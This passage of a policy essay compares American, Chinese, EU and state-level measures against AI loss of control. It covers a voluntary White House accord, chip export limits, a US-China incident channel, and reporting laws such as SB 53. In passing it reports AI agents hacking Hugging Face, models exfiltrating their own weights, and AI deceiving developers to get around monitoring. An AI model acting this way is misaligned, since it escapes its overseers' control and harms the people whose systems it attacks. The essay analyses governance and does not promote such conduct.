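President Trump has mostly spoken against slowing AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, when leading AI executives called for a slower pace, he replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

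Four days after that summit, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Under the accord, an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

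The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies is a real commitment on loss of control, because it covers models that do things their developers didn't intend as well as people who misuse them. But it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

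The accord might still have helped before the attack on Hugging Face, because a separate team responsible for following up alerts might have looked more closely at the one OpenAI's staff dismissed. But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to stop a test, warn a victim or tell the government.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. American officials now use the term for ordinary AI, so a government dialogue on "super intelligence" isn't evidence that they expect machines far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but its own statements still refer to AI.

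Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Such a body could help agencies work together, but appointing a leader doesn't give it legal power over developers. That would take a new law or a power Congress has already granted, such as the export controls that made Anthropic halt access to two models in June.

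Federal agencies also test models before release. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, describes a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen their models. The Commerce Department has its own testing centre. In 2025 it renamed the centre and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign systems. Tests of hacking ability are relevant to loss of control, since an AI would need that ability to escape, but they don't show whether the AI would obey. Tests before release can also miss models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack.

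The US government has put some money into understanding and controlling AI systems. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on the problem, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Spending on military AI is far larger. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, while Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has since been renamed. Much of the military money would buy drones and other hardware, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but military AI would still receive more.

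The strictest federal measures target China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Slowing Chinese developers might delay an escape in China, but it doesn't make American systems any less likely to escape.

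Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit building or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. Sanders has since urged the "new Democratic majority" to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari says that a pause can't wait until 2027. Even with a majority, supporters would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown is less sweeping, so it may have a better chance of passing.

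| American measure | Main concern | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Loss of control; cyber, biological and chemical threats | No |
| Screening before release | Dangerous abilities | No, developers volunteer |
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | Rivals | Yes |
| Proposed power to order a shutdown | Loss of control | Only if Congress passes it |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Loss of control | Only if Congress passes it |

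### What China's official texts say

Chinese official documents describe loss of control more directly than most American ones. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, includes the risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for risk warning and emergency response systems. At the White House in September 2026, he said AI development should always be "under human control".

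The framework is non-binding guidance. China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore have a dangerous internal model, as OpenAI did, without breaking these rules.

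Xi's word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Chinese officials often use it for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and a one-party state has its own reasons to want AI that obeys it. An AI that escaped everyone's control would threaten the Party, and so would one that obeyed an ambitious general, so promises to keep AI under control could be about either danger.

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so an AI that disobeyed its commanders would also break a basic political rule. Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously Chinese officers take this possibility. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government said weapons should stay under human control and states shouldn't seek absolute military advantage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens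 of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. The articles mostly raised practical concerns, such as poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. These concerns would matter in any army, and they aren't evidence of a plan to keep a highly capable AI loyal to the Party.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and China's published plans mostly support this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets no deadline for AGI.

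China's chip purchases also suggest that it is not rushing to build superintelligence first. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably many years behind. A government determined to build superintelligence first would probably have bought every good chip available. Avoiding dependence on an American supplier makes more sense in a long contest than in a short one. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, so his account calls for some caution.

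Leading Chinese companies, however, are racing to achieve AGI, as are leading American ones, according to *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate aim was superintelligence. The reports of chip smuggling and of Chinese companies renting computing power abroad also suggest that some want more than they can get at home.

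When Chinese commentators talk about a race, they often mean one for markets and partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed Washington feared China was gaining the upper hand, partly because China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. In the United States, an official commission that advises Congress on China explicitly called for a race to AGI in 2024, recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

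The claim is fairly accurate for the Chinese government's public priorities but much less accurate for the companies. This is only partly reassuring, because Alibaba could bring China close to superintelligence without Xi ever deciding to race for it, and the government might then find it hard to give up the advantage.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments agreed on a new dialogue around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026)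 reports that chip export controls were not part of the discussion.

China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the dialogue during those September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue and an incident channel. China scheduled the next round for November in the official list published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and the White House promised it "by November 2026" in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

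It is unclear whether that round took place, and it has no confirmed results so far. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the officials' session was a separate event. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as planned for that month and suggested that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system.

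The incident channel has a clearer purpose. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could use the channel to tell Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. Since the advice in RAND's exercises depended on whom the players suspected, a quick and credible message could matter a great deal. Bessent has said future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

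But the US and Chinese governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the early signs of an AI's escape might never reach the other government.

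Triolo also points out that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Until OpenAI recognised its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to tell the Chinese. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support for the dialogue produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and agree on thresholds.

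Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

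The word "major" leaves a large gap. An AI agent that spends months inside a rival's networks, collecting passwords and mapping the grid, might not count as a major operation until it cuts the power. A person could also count as "involved" just by approving the mission at the start. The understanding is better suited to preventing an automated missile strike than the kind of hacking that OpenAI's agents did in July.

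### Rules that developers must follow

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, names loss of control as one of four risks they must always consider. A developer that signs the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

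The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect Europeans from an agent that their own government had trained to hack. In 2026 the EU also agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027. Those rules include human oversight of AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Major developers must publish their safety plans and regularly send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries fill a gap in both the federal tests and the Chinese rules. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only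 if it causes death or injury. An AI's deception of its developer to get around monitoring may count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is doubtful whether the law would have covered it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state can do much about a federal military system. Trump has also signed executive orders meant to limit state regulation of AI. These orders can't repeal state laws, but federal lawyers can challenge the laws in court.

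The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council about AI's risks on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. A briefing doesn't bind anyone, and the United States or China could veto a resolution that did. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but the US government told the Council in 2025 that it rejected centralised global control of AI. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI, but its remit excludes military uses.

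### Why do measures lag behind words?

Leaders may not believe that AI could escape, and some respected researchers would support them. TVW cites Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI. But complete disbelief doesn't fit an accord against unintended hacking or Bessent's remarks about uncontrollable agents. Officials seem to accept that agents can break into websites, because it has happened, but to expect that companies will always be able to fix the problem. The accord fits this view, since it has several layers for finding faults but no plan for a fault that nobody can fix.

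Fear of falling behind explains more of what the US government refuses to do. It has welcomed audits and talks, which barely slow development, but rejected a general slowdown. It tightened the chip rules in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the trust dilemma, a government acts this way when it doubts that its rival will hold back. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. If rules follow, that would be a large change from September.

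The fear explains China's choices less well if its government isn't racing. It also doesn't explain why the United States has no national requirement to report AI incidents, since writing a report takes a company almost no time.

Governments also rely on AI companies for expertise, economic growth and military technology, which helps explain why American safety measures take the form of promises. Even alarmed executives may not offer more than that. In late 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in, according to Common Dreams.

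The government can still be tough with a developer it relies on. The Pentagon was willing to punish Anthropic when it thought the company was restricting military decisions. The companies' opposition can't be the whole explanation either, because in signing the accord they accepted, at least in public, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Fear of losing the race probably explains most of the resistance to slowing down, while reliance on companies explains why so many other measures are voluntary. Disbelief is harder to measure, because a leader who doubts the danger and one who fears losing the race would make many of the same choices. They might differ on mandatory incident reporting. It would hardly slow anyone down, and the channel with China can't work without it, so a government that believed in the danger would have little reason to refuse it.
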